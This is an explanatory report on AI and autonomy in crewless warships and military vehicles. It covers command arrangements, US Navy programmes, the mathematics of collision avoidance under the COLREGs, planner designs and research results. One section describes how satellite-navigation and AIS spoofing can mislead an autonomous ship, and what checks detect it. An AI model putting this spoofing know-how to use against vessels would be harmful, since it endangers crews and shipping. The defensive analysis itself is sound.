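# AI in Naval Vessels and Military Vehicles: Communication, Autonomy and Human Control

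## What is being built, and the terms needed to discuss it

Armed forces are putting artificial intelligence into warships, boats and ground vehicles to do work that crews used to do: steering, monitoring the engines, keeping the radios connected, taking orders, and finding and hitting targets. Any such ship, boat, submarine, vehicle or aircraft is called a platform. Some platforms still carry a crew. An uncrewed surface vessel (USV) is a boat or ship that operates with nobody aboard, whether a person steers it remotely or its own software does. Uncrewed vehicles do similar work on land. According to Stars and Stripes (2026), Ukrainian forces fetch wounded soldiers with armoured robotic vehicles, some of which have kept going through mine blasts and drone attacks.

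"AI" is a poor label for all of this at once. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that an objection to one kind of military system often fails to carry over to another, and that people should name the system they mean. They adopt a definition on which an AI system pursues objectives that humans set, produces outputs such as predictions or decisions, learns from data and improves its own behaviour. Much of the software on a crewless ship falls short of that. A rule that starts the second fuel pump when the first one stops has learned nothing. It is easier to go by function:

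| Function | What goes in | What comes out | One way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Radar, cameras, satellite position, charts, the mission order | Course and speed | It misses a small wooden boat at night |
| Machinery | Temperatures, pressures, vibration, fuel levels | Engine settings, a switch to a backup, a warning to the operator | A part breaks that only a person with a wrench could fix |
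| Communications | Signal strength, noise, waiting messages | A choice of channel, and of what to send first | Jamming (deliberate radio noise) drowns every channel |
| Human interface | A typed or spoken order | A plan for the platform, or a report in plain language | The software misreads the order |
| Weapons | Tracks: running estimates of each object's position, course, speed and identity | A proposed target, or a shot | It takes a neutral ship for a hostile one |

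The programs that turn sensor data and a mission order into steering, speed and equipment commands go by the name of autonomy software.

### Remote control, automation, autonomy

Under remote control, a person makes the steering decisions and the platform carries them out. *Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains with Unmanned Surface Vessel* (Plummer, 2026) is a photograph of a US Navy robotics specialist remotely steering Seahawk, a 42-metre USV, through a "local teleoperated control system".

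Automation means that a machine follows a fixed rule. For example, a ship's autopilot holds a compass heading even if that heading leads onto a reef.

In an autonomous system, people set the aim and the software chooses the actions. In the US Navy's 2026 trials of medium-sized uncrewed surface vessels (USVs), for example, each vessel had to run for roughly 26 hours and more than 360 nautical miles on a single input from a control station, according to The Vanguard USA's *Navy to buy 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels for $1.2B*. The trials also assessed whether the vessels could navigate under the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea.

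Seahawk also has its own autonomy software, so the same vessel appears under two of these headings. These terms describe how a platform is performing a particular function at a particular time. The statement "the Navy has an autonomous ship" therefore leaves out which functions are autonomous and when.

With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If that person is not on board, both arrangements need a command link, which is the radio, satellite or acoustic connection that carries orders to the platform and reports from it.

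One vessel can mix these arrangements. The American defence firm L3Harris (2023) described its vessels as autonomous "at the platform level with remote control of high-end mission payloads", a payload being whatever the vessel carries for its task. Suppose such a vessel is on patrol 200 miles from shore. Its software turns to avoid a fishing boat, and an officer ashore is on the loop because they see the turn on a screen and could countermand it. The same officer is in the loop for the missile launcher, which stays locked until they approve a particular shot. If the command link then drops, which operators call lost link, the vessel can go on steering with nobody on the loop. The launcher cannot fire unless someone has written the software to permit it. In that case the vessel would look the same from the outside, but it is an autonomous weapon system, a weapon that, once activated, can select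 and engage targets without further action by an operator.

### How navies got here

Warships had automated weapons decades before they had automated steering. In the 1970s and 1980s, sea-skimming missiles cut a crew's warning time to about a minute, and the US Navy fielded defences such as the Phalanx gun and the Aegis combat system, the computers that connect a warship's sensors, displays and weapons. Both have modes that fire without separate human approval for each shot. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched Sea Hunter, a trimaran that the contractor Leidos had developed to trail submarines for long periods with nobody aboard. Leidos won the contract for its successor, Seahawk, in 2017 and delivered it in 2021 after reworking the machinery to run for months without maintenance, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for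 the First Time*. Another test vessel, Ranger, fired an SM-6 missile in 2021.

From 2022 onwards, Ukraine sent small explosive boats against Russia's Black Sea Fleet. They sank or damaged several warships and helped to push much of the fleet east from Sevastopol to Novorossiysk. Operators steered the boats from far away, mostly over satellite links, so the campaign is rather weak evidence for autonomy, though it strongly supports using cheap boats in large numbers. American forces have since made a similar attack. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, confirmed on 13 July 2026 that three Corsairs, 24-foot speedboats from the Texas firm Saronic, had hit the Iranian naval base at Bandar Abbas on one-way attack missions. Janes reports this as the first American use of sea drones in combat.

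### What is at sea now

The US Navy's main purchase is the medium unmanned surface vessel, or MUSV. In March 2026 the Navy cancelled an earlier competition and opened what it calls a marketplace. *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, Gassler and Trinque's (2026) testimony to a Senate subcommittee, explains that under this new approach the Navy would stop paying for prototypes, test vessels that industry already had, and allow any firm whose vessel passed at sea to receive production orders without another competition. On 29 May the U.S. Navy (2026) named seven entrants (Sea Machines, Leidos, Saronic, Galliano Marine Services, PacMar Technologies, Birdon and Huntington Ingalls Industries) and promised $15 million to each whose vessel passed.

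Four months later the Navy ordered 30 vessels, ten each from Galliano, Huntington Ingalls and Saronic, at an average of $40 million each. The first should arrive by 30 September 2027, the end of fiscal year 2027. *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* (Military Times, 2026) lists the requirement as a range of 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots with a 25-ton load. The vessels would carry this load in standard shipping containers, which can hold sensors, communication relays, supplies or weapons, so the Navy can change a vessel's purpose without rebuilding it.

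The price differs sharply from earlier plans. The Navy's fiscal 2024 budget put the first ship of a larger class, with 16 to 32 missile tubes, at $315 million, according to a Congressional Research Service report on the Federation of American Scientists website. The report adds that "lightly manned" might describe those ships better than "unmanned", since a few sailors might sometimes be aboard.

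Seahawk is further along than any of the 30. It moved from prototype to the operational fleet on 14 April 2026, according to OKDiario's *Primera vez, según Leidos*. It is now sailing with the aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt and her escorts, a deployment that Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao announced on 14 October as a first for a carrier group. Sources disagree on when the deployment began. The Maritime Executive reports that the carrier left San Diego on 8 October, while The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* gives late September. Leidos was already describing Seahawk as deployed with the group on 8 September.

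Seahawk carried surveillance equipment and a submarine-hunting sonar but no guns when Leidos delivered it, although Cao invited his audience to "imagine having more guns out there". The Navy has not released details of the vessel's current equipment, and Leidos does not claim that it is armed. In ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities*, Leidos claims that Seahawk avoids collisions, steers around forbidden areas, switches to another communications path when the main one fails, and in testing reached its waypoints without GPS. The last two abilities matter most when an enemy is interfering with radio signals. These are a manufacturer's claims about its own product, and the deployment is partly a way to test them. In Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship*, outside experts say the deployment could lay the foundation for how the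 Navy plans to use such vessels.

Companies are building autonomous naval systems ahead of orders. In October 2026 the South Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai and the American defence firm Anduril reported a trial near Long Beach, California, with a 368-ton support vessel that the US Navy used to operate. HD Hyundai's VAOne software handled navigation and worked with Anduril's Lattice, which merges sensor data and manages missions. According to the companies' statement, relayed in The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy*, the vessel navigated by itself, accepted changes of mission, worked with other vessels and responded to system failures. The US and South Korean navies took part. The trial lasted about three and a half hours, and people at control stations ashore could at least watch the vessel in real time throughout. It demonstrated the system's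 functions but was too short to show much about endurance.

A month later the two firms presented ASV Alpha, a 600-ton vessel with nowhere for a crew to sleep or work. It has no buyer yet. SlashGear's *HD Hyundai Wants To Sell The US Navy A 600-Ton Unmanned Warship* lists what VAOne is supposed to manage on the vessel: navigation, machinery monitoring, damage response, mission planning, payloads and tactical coordination. One software package would therefore cover most of the table above.

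Britain wants crewless escorts too. The head of the Royal Navy, General Sir Gwyn Jenkins, expects the first to sail beside crewed warships within two years, according to Thubron in *Crewless warship concept pushes autonomous naval warfare closer to reality*. The British arm of the shipbuilder Navantia has offered a design for the role that is 75 metres long, weighs about 1,000 tonnes and has no bridge, but it has not given a price or a construction timeline.

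Less is certain about China. A state shipbuilder exhibited a 58-metre crewless trimaran at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, and the military parade in Beijing in September 2025 included large crewless submarines. These displays show that China is building such hulls, but not how well the software steers them or how much it does without a remote operator.

### The rescue off Oman

On the night of 8 June 2026, US Eastern time, an American Apache helicopter went down off the coast of Oman with two soldiers aboard. President Trump said Iran had shot it down, while CENTCOM said it was still investigating. A Corsair, a crewless boat, picked up the soldiers and carried them to another spot on the water, where a helicopter hoisted them aboard. CENTCOM spokesman Captain Tim Hawkins gave this account in DefenseScoop's *Autonomous Corsair maritime drone rescues US military pilots after crash near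 Oman* (2026). It appears to be the first time a crewless boat has recovered people in a military search and rescue.

The official account does not show how much the boat did by itself. In *U.S. Army Crew Safely Rescued After Helicopter Lost at Sea* (2026), CENTCOM credited its naval component and the 82nd Airborne Division with leading the effort, listed Task Force 59 (the Navy's test unit for crewless vessels and AI in the region) among the supporting units, and gave a time of about two hours, but did not mention a boat. Hawkins later told reporters what the Corsair had accomplished, but in the remarks they published he did not explain who or what had steered it, or who had spotted the men.

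Reporters filled the gap in different ways. The Reuters story in MarineLink's *US Navy Drone Rescues Apache Helicopter Crew* (2026) reports that the drone found the crew as well as rescuing them. DefenseScoop's reporter wrote that the boat's sensors "likely" helped to locate them, an inference from the product sheet. TWZ's *This Is The Corsair Drone Boat That Plucked The Downed Apache Crew* describes human operators as in the loop by datalink when Corsairs work. It also quotes a 2024 Saronic press release promising that the boat could identify, follow and intercept targets even in "communications denied environments". These two descriptions cannot both hold at the same moment, because operators cannot approve an action over a link the enemy has cut. They must either have approved it earlier or not at all.

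It is well established that the rescue was crewless, but not that it was autonomous. The rescued men were in stable condition, and Stars and Stripes points out that a robot with no medic aboard would be of limited help to someone with severe injuries.

### Why navies want these vessels, and the doubts

The case for USVs rests on cost, numbers and reduced risk to sailors. Gassler and Trinque told the Senate that USVs would scout, screen and harass for the main fleet, add cheap hulls that the Navy can field quickly, and go where commanders would hesitate to send a crew. In their plan, crewed ships "will assure command and control" of the robotic ones in the hardest fighting. That is a sensible answer to a failing command link, but if crewed ships must stay close to maintain the link, some of the sailors are back in danger.

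The Australian Naval Institute's *New role for uncrewed ships*, citing Breaking Defense, reports that the US Navy is still struggling to explain how and when autonomous vessels will become a core part of its arsenal. In June, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the Navy needed to rethink quickly how it invests in robotic systems. Gassler lost her post on 5 August, less than four months after testifying. Blue Water Autonomy and Saildrone, two firms the Navy did not select, are suing over the selection.

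In a 2025 test off California, one crewless boat ran into another. The 2026 trials went better, and six of the seven entrants met the terms. Birdon did not, according to The Vanguard USA. But a 26-hour run over 360 nautical miles averages about 14 knots, while a vessel using the full range and speed in the requirement would travel for 100 hours at 25 knots. The Navy wants these vessels for much longer deployments than that. For the next round of trials, it has dropped the requirements for high speed and refuelling at sea to keep more companies in the competition.

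## How a crewless ship sees and avoids collisions

A vessel that runs for 26 hours on a single order, as the US Navy's 2026 trials demanded, will meet other ships with nobody on the bridge to notice them. Its software has to do a watch officer's job: find out what is nearby, predict whether it will come too close, work out who must move, and steer. The COLREGs "shall apply to all vessels upon the high seas", in the wording of NOAA's *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules*, the American government's edition, and an empty bridge earns no exemption. (They also require a proper lookout, and whether cameras and software can be one is a legal question.)

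Most designs run the same cycle. *A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan et al., 2026) describes a typical one, built at Texas A&M University with the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), which certifies ships. One module estimates the position and velocity of the ship and of everything around it. The next compares predicted passing distances with fixed thresholds and, if they are too small, triggers a planner to pick new waypoints. A guidance module joins the waypoints into a smooth path, and a controller moves the rudder and sets the propeller speed. The cycle then repeats with new sensor measurements.

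### From sensors to tracks

No single sensor is enough for a crewless ship to avoid collisions. Radar measures range and bearing by day and night, but a small wooden or fibreglass boat reflects little of the beam and can be lost among the echoes from waves. A camera gives an accurate bearing and may show what kind of vessel it is, but it measures range poorly and is of little use in fog. The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is a radio broadcast in which a ship reports its name, position, course and speed. AIS provides the most information of the three but is the least dependable for a navy, because many small craft carry no transmitter, warships often switch theirs off, and a receiver cannot check from the message alone whether it is true. A satellite receiver supplies the ship's own position, which the software needs to plot anything on a chart.

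Sensor fusion turns these reports into tracks. The software first matches each new measurement to an existing track or starts a new one. It then corrects the track, giving more weight to the prediction or the measurement, whichever is more certain. Suppose the software can predict a ship's position to within 30 metres and a new radar echo is accurate to within 60 metres. The Kalman filter, the standard method, weights each inversely to the square of its error, so it moves the estimate 30²/(30² + 60²), or one-fifth, of the way towards the echo. The uncertainty then grows again until the next echo.

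When the software matches sensor readings to vessels, it can make mistakes without raising an alarm. It can swap the tracks of two fishing boats that pass close together, or show one ship as two if the ship's AIS position disagrees with its radar echo.

Manufacturers already sell collision detection and avoidance as a finished function. Huntington Ingalls and a partner delivered two 27-foot interceptor craft with AI-based sensor fusion and COLREGs-compliant navigation to the US Marine Corps in December 2025, according to Baird Maritime's *VESSEL REVIEW*. The company claims the software has run for 12,000 hours at sea across more than 30 platforms, and for more than 2,200 hours in government-led tests. The number of close encounters and how often a person had to step in would be more informative than hours, because time on an empty ocean hardly tests collision avoidance.

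### Predicting a near miss

Once there is a track, the prediction is short. Let r be the other ship's position relative to own ship, and v her velocity relative to own ship. If both ships hold their course and speed, they are closest at time

t = -(r·v)/|v|²

and the miss distance at that moment is

|r + vt|.

While the ships are closing, r·v is negative and t is positive. A negative t means they have already passed. Human officers also use the range and time at closest approach. *Adaptive Training for Nautical Rules of the Road* (2026) describes a training system in which students must report both for the ship that endangers them.

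For example, suppose own ship heads north at 15 knots, and another ship, 3 nautical miles east and 4 north of own ship, heads west at 12 knots. The relative position is r = (3, 4), and the relative velocity is v = (-12, 0) - (0, 15) = (-12, -15). Then r·v = -96 and |v|² = 369, so the time to closest approach is t = 96/369 of an hour, or about 15.6 minutes. By then the other ship has just crossed ahead, and the miss distance is about 0.16 nautical miles (290 metres), which is far too close for two large ships.

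The COLREGs contain a cruder test that needs no computer. Under Rule 7, a risk of collision exists if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel "does not appreciably change" (quoted from OpenJurist's *Part B*, a reprint of the US inland version). Here the other ship's bearing changes only from 37 to 34 degrees in ten minutes, while the range shrinks from 5 miles to 1.8, so an officer with a hand compass would also suspect a risk of collision.

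If the radar misreads the other ship's speed as 13 knots instead of 12, the predicted miss distance more than doubles, from about 0.16 miles to 0.35. The correct distance is |4×12 - 3×15|/|v|, or 3/19.2. The numerator is a small difference between two large numbers, 48 and 45, so a slight error in either changes the result greatly. At 13 knots the numerator becomes 52 minus 45, and at 11.25 knots it is zero, which predicts a direct hit. If the software acts only when the predicted miss falls below 0.3 miles, the 13-knot reading will keep it from acting.

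One remedy is to predict every position and heading the other vessel could reach, rather than a single point. In *Staying on Spec*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) compute this set for the disturbances they measured, then find the best and worst values of each danger test over it. If even the best value indicates danger, the ship should act. If only the worst value does, the software at least records the result as uncertain. They report better risk detection than with a commonly used risk measure, especially in waves, though their hardware tests used model vessels 1 and 2.6 metres long.

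### Who gives way, and which way to turn

The COLREGs sort encounters by geometry. An overtaking vessel keeps clear of the one it overtakes. Two power-driven vessels meeting head-on both turn to starboard (right). When two power-driven vessels are crossing, Rule 15 in OpenJurist's *Subpart II* requires the one with the other on its starboard side to keep out of the way, and it should avoid crossing ahead. The vessel that must keep clear is called the give-way vessel, while the other, the stand-on vessel, holds its course and speed so that its movements stay predictable.

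In the worked case the other ship is 37 degrees off own ship's starboard bow, so own ship must give way. If own ship immediately turns 30 degrees to starboard, the predicted miss distance grows to about 1.7 miles and it passes behind the other ship. A turn of 30 degrees to port would give about 1.5 miles but take own ship across the other's bow. A planner that compared only distances would rate the two turns almost equally, but the starboard turn is clearly preferable under the rules. If own ship waits ten minutes before making the starboard turn, the predicted miss distance is only 0.7 miles.

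### Why "good seamanship" is hard to encode

A programmer can write that much down, but Rule 8 is harder. It asks for action "made in ample time and with due regard to the observance of good seamanship", and for turns large enough to be "readily apparent" to the other vessel. A loaded tanker and a harbour launch need very different amounts of time, which also vary with traffic, depth and visibility. The drafters left the number of minutes to the judgement of trained people.

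Software needs a number for "safe distance", but the *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) points out that there is no standard one. The review describes an attempt to reduce the problem with fuzzy logic, which rates the safety of each passing distance between 0 and 1 instead of drawing a line between safe and unsafe. This avoids abrupt changes in behaviour, but someone still has to decide how the rating changes with distance. The review also cites an analysis of 513 collisions in which breaches of the COLREGs were the largest contributing factor, so the standard set by human crews is lower than the phrase "good seamanship" suggests.

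Even the geometric rules involve choices. Dietrich and colleagues count an encounter as head-on if the other vessel is within 10 degrees of the bow, and as crossing if it is between 10 and 112.5 degrees to the right, with further conditions on its heading. The danger must also persist for a set period before it counts. The 112.5-degree limit comes from the COLREGs, which use that angle to define overtaking. The 10-degree limit is an engineering interpretation of a rule about "nearly reciprocal" courses, and two ships programmed with different interpretations could assign themselves incompatible roles.

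Rule 2(b) allows a ship to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger, and Rule 17(b) requires the stand-on vessel to act when the give-way vessel alone can no longer prevent a collision. Software on a stand-on vessel therefore has to judge whether the give-way vessel is about to turn. If it acts too early, it may turn into the path of a ship that was just starting its own manoeuvre, but if it waits until it is certain, it may have no room left to avoid a collision.

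The COLREGs define duties between pairs of vessels, so a ship that meets two or more others can have conflicting duties. In *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) give the example of a ship that must hold her course because one vessel is overtaking her, but must also turn because another is crossing from starboard. The rules do not establish which duty takes priority. Lercher and colleagues' method ranks collision avoidance above both duties and, like the rules, leaves the two unranked relative to each other. Each vessel then looks for a combination of manoeuvres in which no vessel would gain by changing only its own. In seven test encounters with up to four vessels, the researchers could trace every broken rule to a conflict with a higher-priority or unranked duty, or to the ship's physical limits.

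That is an advantage when an investigator asks why a ship turned. The drawback is that the vessels have to exchange proposed manoeuvres by radio. A fishing boat without such software cannot take part, nor can a warship that is keeping radio silence or being jammed by an enemy.

### Rules, optimisation and learned policies

The oldest way to build a planner is to write a list of conditions and responses. For example, if the encounter is a crossing and the other ship is to starboard, the ship turns right by a set number of degrees. Such a list is easy to read, but it works poorly in situations its designers did not foresee. Lercher and colleagues mention simulators in which a vessel responds to the first conflict detected, even though a later one may be more urgent.

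Optimisation treats the rules as limits on a search. A companion paper from the Texas group, Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation*, shows the steps:

1. For each vessel whose predicted time and distance at closest approach fall below set thresholds, the software marks every velocity of own ship that would lead to a collision. On a plot of possible velocities these form a wedge.
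2. It widens the wedge by the largest expected error in the other vessel's position and speed.
3. The COLREGs determine on which side of the wedge own ship must stay.
4. From the velocities that remain, a solver picks the one closest to the planned course and speed, and the ship moves towards it as fast as her engines and rudder permit.

The method covers shallow water with circles and treats them as stationary obstacles, so one calculation handles both collision and grounding. If no safe velocity remains, the planner commands a stop, but a large ship can take a mile or more to stop, and once stopped in a busy lane it is itself an obstacle. The wedge is also valid only if the other vessel keeps its course.

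Other optimisers, known as model predictive control, simulate several minutes ahead and score each option for collision risk, rule-breaking and wasted effort. They account better for the ship's slow handling, but need more computing as traffic grows. Lercher and colleagues object to the scoring, arguing that a change to a single weight can alter the ship's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict or audit.

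A learned policy is a neural network trained in a simulator, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes. It can learn manoeuvres for crowded water that nobody programmed, but it needs a lot of training data, and engineers cannot easily tell why it chose a particular turn. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) addresses the second problem by testing the policy's behaviour. It expresses the COLREGs as a formal test: once an encounter has lasted long enough, the give-way vessel must manoeuvre within a set time and be free of collision risk within twice that time. The method then searches for situations in which the policy fails this test and trains it further on them. This should find failures that random training would miss, though it cannot prove that none are left.

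For basic collision avoidance, optimisation with the rules as explicit limits looks like the best trade-off of the three, mainly because an engineer can identify the limit that produced a turn. All three depend on the tracks, and even a planner that applies the COLREGs perfectly will manoeuvre badly around a ship if its estimate of that ship's speed is wrong.

### Bad weather off Los Angeles

Patil and colleagues used their simulator to test how deteriorating radar affects collision avoidance. They put a 175-metre container ship under autonomous control in a virtual Port of Los Angeles, with one ship approaching from the side and another head-on. All three travelled at 10 metres per second (about 19 knots), and the two approaching ships followed fixed paths. The weather ranged from ideal to severe, with severe meaning 100 millimetres of rain an hour, dense fog and 1.5-metre waves.

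Rain and fog absorb part of the radar's energy, and the echo already weakens with the fourth power of range, so bad weather most affects the radar's view of distant ships. In ideal weather, the radar's estimates were accurate to about 0.1 metres in position and 0.02 metres per second in speed. In severe weather, the errors reached about 60 metres and 15 metres per second, then shrank as the ships drew closer. The ships were travelling at only 10 metres per second, so a speed estimate with that much error is nearly worthless. In the worked case above, a difference of one knot doubled the predicted miss distance.

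As one would expect, the avoidance trigger began to flicker. It fired at 20.15, 21.55, 22.35 and 29.75 seconds although the other ships were still outside the collision zone. Own ship turned early and swung up to 55 degrees off her heading, against 31.5 degrees in ideal weather. The closest distances came out like this:

| Conditions | Closest to crossing ship | Closest to head-on ship |
|---|---|---|
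| Ideal weather, standard radar | 606 m | 701 m |
| Moderate weather, standard radar | 607 m | 784 m |
| Severe weather, standard radar | 610 m | 1,137 m |
| Severe weather, strong radar | 606 m | 771 m |
| Severe weather, weak radar | 605 m | 1,089 m |

The ship passed other vessels at a greater distance in the storm because false alarms made it swerve, and Patil and colleagues rightly reject the reading that the storm made it safer. In a crowded channel, an unnecessary swerve can create the next dangerous encounter. With the stronger radar, the ship returned to something near its fair-weather path. Passing distance is therefore a poor measure of an autonomous ship's performance unless testers also count needless manoeuvres. Requiring a danger to persist for some seconds before the ship reacts, as Dietrich and colleagues do, would probably prevent some false alarms but delay the response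 to real dangers.

The study is narrow, covering one type of encounter and giving one result per condition, with no measure of variation across repeated runs. It simulates weather mostly as random error around the true positions of two large ships, which is an easier test than conditions that hide a small boat altogether. ABS paid for the work, and some of its staff are co-authors.

### Hazards that need interpretation

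A blue-and-white flag on a buoy means that divers are in the water. A planner that detects only a small floating object will pass it at a distance suited to such an object, without allowing for the divers. Better radar would not solve this problem. In *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), Christensen, Tufte and colleagues tried to solve it with vision-language models, AI models that take in images and text and answer in words.

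In Christensen and colleagues' system, the model can only choose from options that ordinary software prepares. After an alert, the software finds the water in one camera image, draws up to 15 short straight paths that stay on it with some margin, and numbers them. The model picks a number, or zero to hold position. If it takes too long or returns something unusable, the vessel holds position. The choice only has to keep the vessel safe until a person takes over. Christensen and colleagues modelled this arrangement on a draft international code for autonomous ships. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted the final code in May 2026. The code is voluntary for at least two years and applies to large cargo ships on international voyages, according to IMO (2026).

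The main test used 40 harbour scenes from a small research vessel. Ten showed a diver flag, ten a person in the water, ten a fire and ten a warning sign. The flags and people were real, and an image generator added the fires and signs.

The best model scored 0.87 out of 1 for describing the hazard, its implications and a sensible response, and took 59 seconds. A faster model scored 0.83 in under six seconds. OpenAI's models scored highest, and another OpenAI model marked the answers. The answers were not labelled by company, but the marking could still have favoured a familiar style.

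Choosing a path was harder than describing the scene. At least eleven people judged the options for each scene, and the best model picked a path they found acceptable in 68% of scenes. Always taking the path furthest to starboard was acceptable in 50%, and always holding position in 45%. With only 40 scenes, the uncertainty ranges overlap (52 to 80% for the model, 35 to 65% for starboard), so the model's advantage is plausible but not established. In the ten fire scenes, the chosen paths took the simulated vessel an average of 3.5 metres further from the flames after a minute, while keeping course brought it 4.3 metres nearer. One scene accounted for 19.5 metres, more than half of the chosen paths' total gain.

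The models' failures on diver flags are more worrying than their average scores. Across all the models, 64% of answers about the flags fell into the lowest-scoring quarter, against 1.4% of answers about fires. The models tended to mistake the flag for an ordinary buoy. Fires are conspicuous, but the ones in the test were also artificial, while the diver flags were real. Christensen and colleagues concede that edited scenes may be easier. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

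The trial of human takeover consisted of five runs on the water with a diver flag. A person raised the alert by hand. The model chose a path, the vessel began to follow it at one knot, and an operator ashore read the model's explanation, took over with a joystick and brought the vessel safely to the dock. Every step worked, so the handover is mechanically sound. The trial did not test whether the system would have noticed the flag by itself. It also doesn't show how people would cope with a real surprise, because there were only five runs and the operator was expecting an alert.

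The model took about 30 seconds to answer. In that time, a boat at one knot travels 15 metres and a warship at 15 knots travels about 230. The system also relied on the internet to reach the models, which ran on the suppliers' computers, and the joystick needed a separate link. If the signal drops during the handover, the vessel resumes steering itself. A naval version would need a model on board and a default response if nobody takes over.

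### False positions and false ships

Besides rain, a crewless ship may face an enemy who deliberately tries to mislead it. Christensen and colleagues list the jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation among the failures that designers can foresee.

Satellite navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach a ship. An attacker can send stronger counterfeits that match the true signals at first, then slowly shift the ship's calculated position. In 2013 a team from the University of Texas did this to a yacht in the Mediterranean, with the owner's consent. The yacht turned to correct a drift that did not exist, while its displays showed it on the planned line. A crewless ship could be led out of its channel or into a forbidden area in the same way, while the chart on the operator's screen looks normal.

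Radar collision avoidance still partly works during such an attack. Radar measures range and bearing from own ship, so r and v in the formulas above do not depend on latitude and longitude. The attack is more likely to affect how the software assigns roles under the COLREGs. The software finds another ship's true course by adding own ship's velocity to the relative velocity. If it takes own ship's velocity from a spoofed receiver, it may mistake a crossing ship for one that own ship is overtaking.

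False AIS messages can mislead a crewless ship about the vessels around it. In June 2021 AIS tracks showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate heading for the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both tied up in Odesa. A vessel that obeys the COLREGs automatically would turn right to avoid a phantom ship on its starboard bow, and anybody with a suitable transmitter can create one. A sender can also report a real ship in the wrong place, or create so many phantoms that the planner finds no way through. ABS's *Brief* (2026) notes that the IMO has introduced a newer data system as an alternative to AIS. A better system does not solve this problem unless receivers can also verify who sent a message.

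Inertial sensors are the ship's main defence against a false satellite position. Accelerometers and gyroscopes inside the hull measure every change in speed and direction without an outside signal that an attacker could forge, and the software adds up these changes from the last trusted position. If the satellite position jumps half a mile and the accelerometers recorded no matching acceleration, the software should reject the jump. But the inertial estimate drifts, and an uncorrected constant error of 0.001 metres per second squared grows to 180 metres in ten minutes (½ × 0.001 × 600²). An attacker who moves the false position slowly enough can therefore stay within the error that the software already tolerates.

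Other measurements narrow that gap. The depth under the keel and the radar outline of a coast should both match the chart. A log that measures speed through the water gives a rough check on satellite speed. If the ship's own position is false, the AIS positions of ships that report accurately will all sit off their radar echoes by the same distance in the same direction, which is a strong sign that its own receiver is at fault. A single AIS contact with no echo where a large ship ought to give one is probably a phantom.

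Ignoring a real boat is worse than avoiding one that isn't there, so a cautious planner will keep some distance from contacts it cannot confirm, and an attacker can exploit that caution. The checks used to confirm contacts work best with the radar on. A warship that is trying to hide may have to switch its radar off, since an enemy can detect the transmissions from far away. The vessel then has to rely on cameras, inertial sensors and broadcasts that anyone can fake.

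## Running engines and equipment with nobody aboard

A ship can carry out its planner's order to turn to starboard only if the engines and rudder still work. On a crewed ship, engineers keep them working. They walk round the machinery at regular intervals to read gauges, and they notice things that no gauge measures, such as a smell of hot oil or a pump that sounds rough. They clean the filters in the fuel and seawater lines, close valves to isolate a leaking pipe, and fight fires. Most of these jobs are small. Changing a clogged fuel filter might take ten minutes, but the engine stops if nobody does it.

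A crewless ship needs a substitute for each of these jobs. Sensors for temperature, pressure, vibration and liquid level replace the engineers' rounds, and cameras and gas detectors cover part of what people see and smell. A motorised valve can isolate a leak, but only if the designers fitted one on that pipe. With two filters side by side, software can switch the flow from a clogged filter to the clean one, but only once until someone services the clogged filter. Firefighting is easier in one respect, because software on an empty ship can flood a compartment with carbon dioxide immediately, while a crew must first get everybody out.

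The machinery control system is software that reads these sensors and operates the engines, pumps, valves and switches. Much of it consists of fixed rules. It also has to update the navigation software on what the machinery can do. If the engines can now deliver only 9 knots, a collision-avoidance planner still set for 15 will choose manoeuvres that the ship cannot perform.

### A bearing runs hot

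Suppose a crewless ship has two diesel engines and is running on one of them. A bearing that supports that engine's crankshaft is normally at 70°C at the current speed, and the manufacturer's alarm is set at 100°C. The bearing is now at 78°C and warming by one degree every ten minutes.

A simple alarm would take more than three and a half hours to go off. A better system predicts the temperature from the engine's load, its speed and the temperature of the seawater that cools it, then compares the prediction with the reading. It can act when the reading is eight degrees above the prediction. Machine learning is useful here because a model can learn what temperature to expect from months of data on a healthy engine.

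Next the software has to work out the cause. If the reading had jumped 40 degrees in a second, the sensor would be at fault, since heavy steel cannot heat up that fast. If every bearing were warming together, the cause would probably be the oil cooler or a blocked seawater inlet. Here only one bearing is warm and its vibration has also increased, so it is probably wearing out. Learned models tend to be weaker at this step than at detection, because engines seldom fail and there are few recorded failures of each kind to learn from.

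The software then reduces the load. The power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so slowing from 15 knots to 12 about halves the power needed. If the temperature levels off, the ship may be able to continue at the lower speed for days. If the temperature keeps rising, the software starts the second engine, checks its oil pressure, lets it warm up, transfers the load and only then stops the first. Stopping the hot engine first would leave the ship drifting, unless it had batteries to propel it in the meantime.

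Finally, the ship reports to shore that one bearing is failing, the second engine is running and no spare is left. The message is short and usually not urgent, so machinery control works well over a slow command link. Someone ashore can take an hour to decide whether the ship should carry on or come home. If the link is down, the ship follows the rule its operators loaded before it sailed.

Combat makes that rule harder to write. On a crewed warship, the captain can order the engineers to override an automatic shutdown and run an engine to destruction, because losing propulsion under fire could mean losing the ship. If nobody is aboard and there is no communications link, someone must already have decided when the software may do the same.

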